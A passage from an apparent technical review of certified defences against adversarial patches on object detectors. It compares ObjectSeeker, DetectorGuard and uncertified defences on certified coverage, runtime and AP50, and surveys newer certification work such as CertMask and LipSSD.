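| ObjectSeeker, COCO, Swin | 69.6 → 68.9 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |

ObjectSeeker certifies far more objects than DetectorGuard and also guarantees the correct class label. It protects best against patches that don't touch the object, such as DPatch in a corner. Most attacks on person detection put the patch on the person, where the guarantee covers only 12 to 23 per cent of objects, or 14 to 27 per cent if the class label doesn't have to be correct. Larger patches lower these percentages but barely affect the results for patches away from the object. The figures are strict, because an object fails if a patch at even one allowed position might hide it, and a patch in the middle of a small object may cover it completely.

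The defence is slow mainly because it runs the detector 121 times per image. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues measured 2.6 seconds per image with DETR and 4.1 seconds with Faster R-CNN, about 75 and 94 times as long as without the defence. Xiang and colleagues reached 40 milliseconds per image on VOC by using eight graphics cards and other optimizations.

The standard guarantee does not cover two people who each wear a patch. To cover two patches, Xiang and colleagues combined the masks in pairs, which requires thousands of masked images. They certified 51.7 per cent of objects against two patches of 0.5 per cent each when the patches were far from the object, and 5.1 per cent when the patches were on it.

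Against actual patches, the best uncertified defences did better than the certified ones, but the weaker uncertified ones did not. In a test with one patch from Huang and colleagues' attack on YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP50 of 87.42 with NutNet (uncertified), 69.16 with ObjectSeeker (certified), 61.92 with SAC (uncertified) and 32.20 without a defence. The attack did not adapt to any of the defences, so the test does not measure the main advantage of a certificate, which is that its guarantee also covers adaptive attacks. DetectorGuard, which is also certified, scored 68.50, but this is hard to interpret as AP50 because DetectorGuard adds no boxes and must have received some credit for its alarms.

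Most recent work on certified defences concerns image classifiers. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved certified accuracy by up to 13.4 per cent over an earlier masking method. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers "certified detection", which means guaranteed detection of an attack on a classifier, not detection of objects. *LipSSD* (2026) limits how much a one-stage object detector's output can change when its input changes, an approach better suited to small changes than to a patch that completely replaces the pixels it covers. No newer certificate for detectors against patches seems to have replaced ObjectSeeker's.
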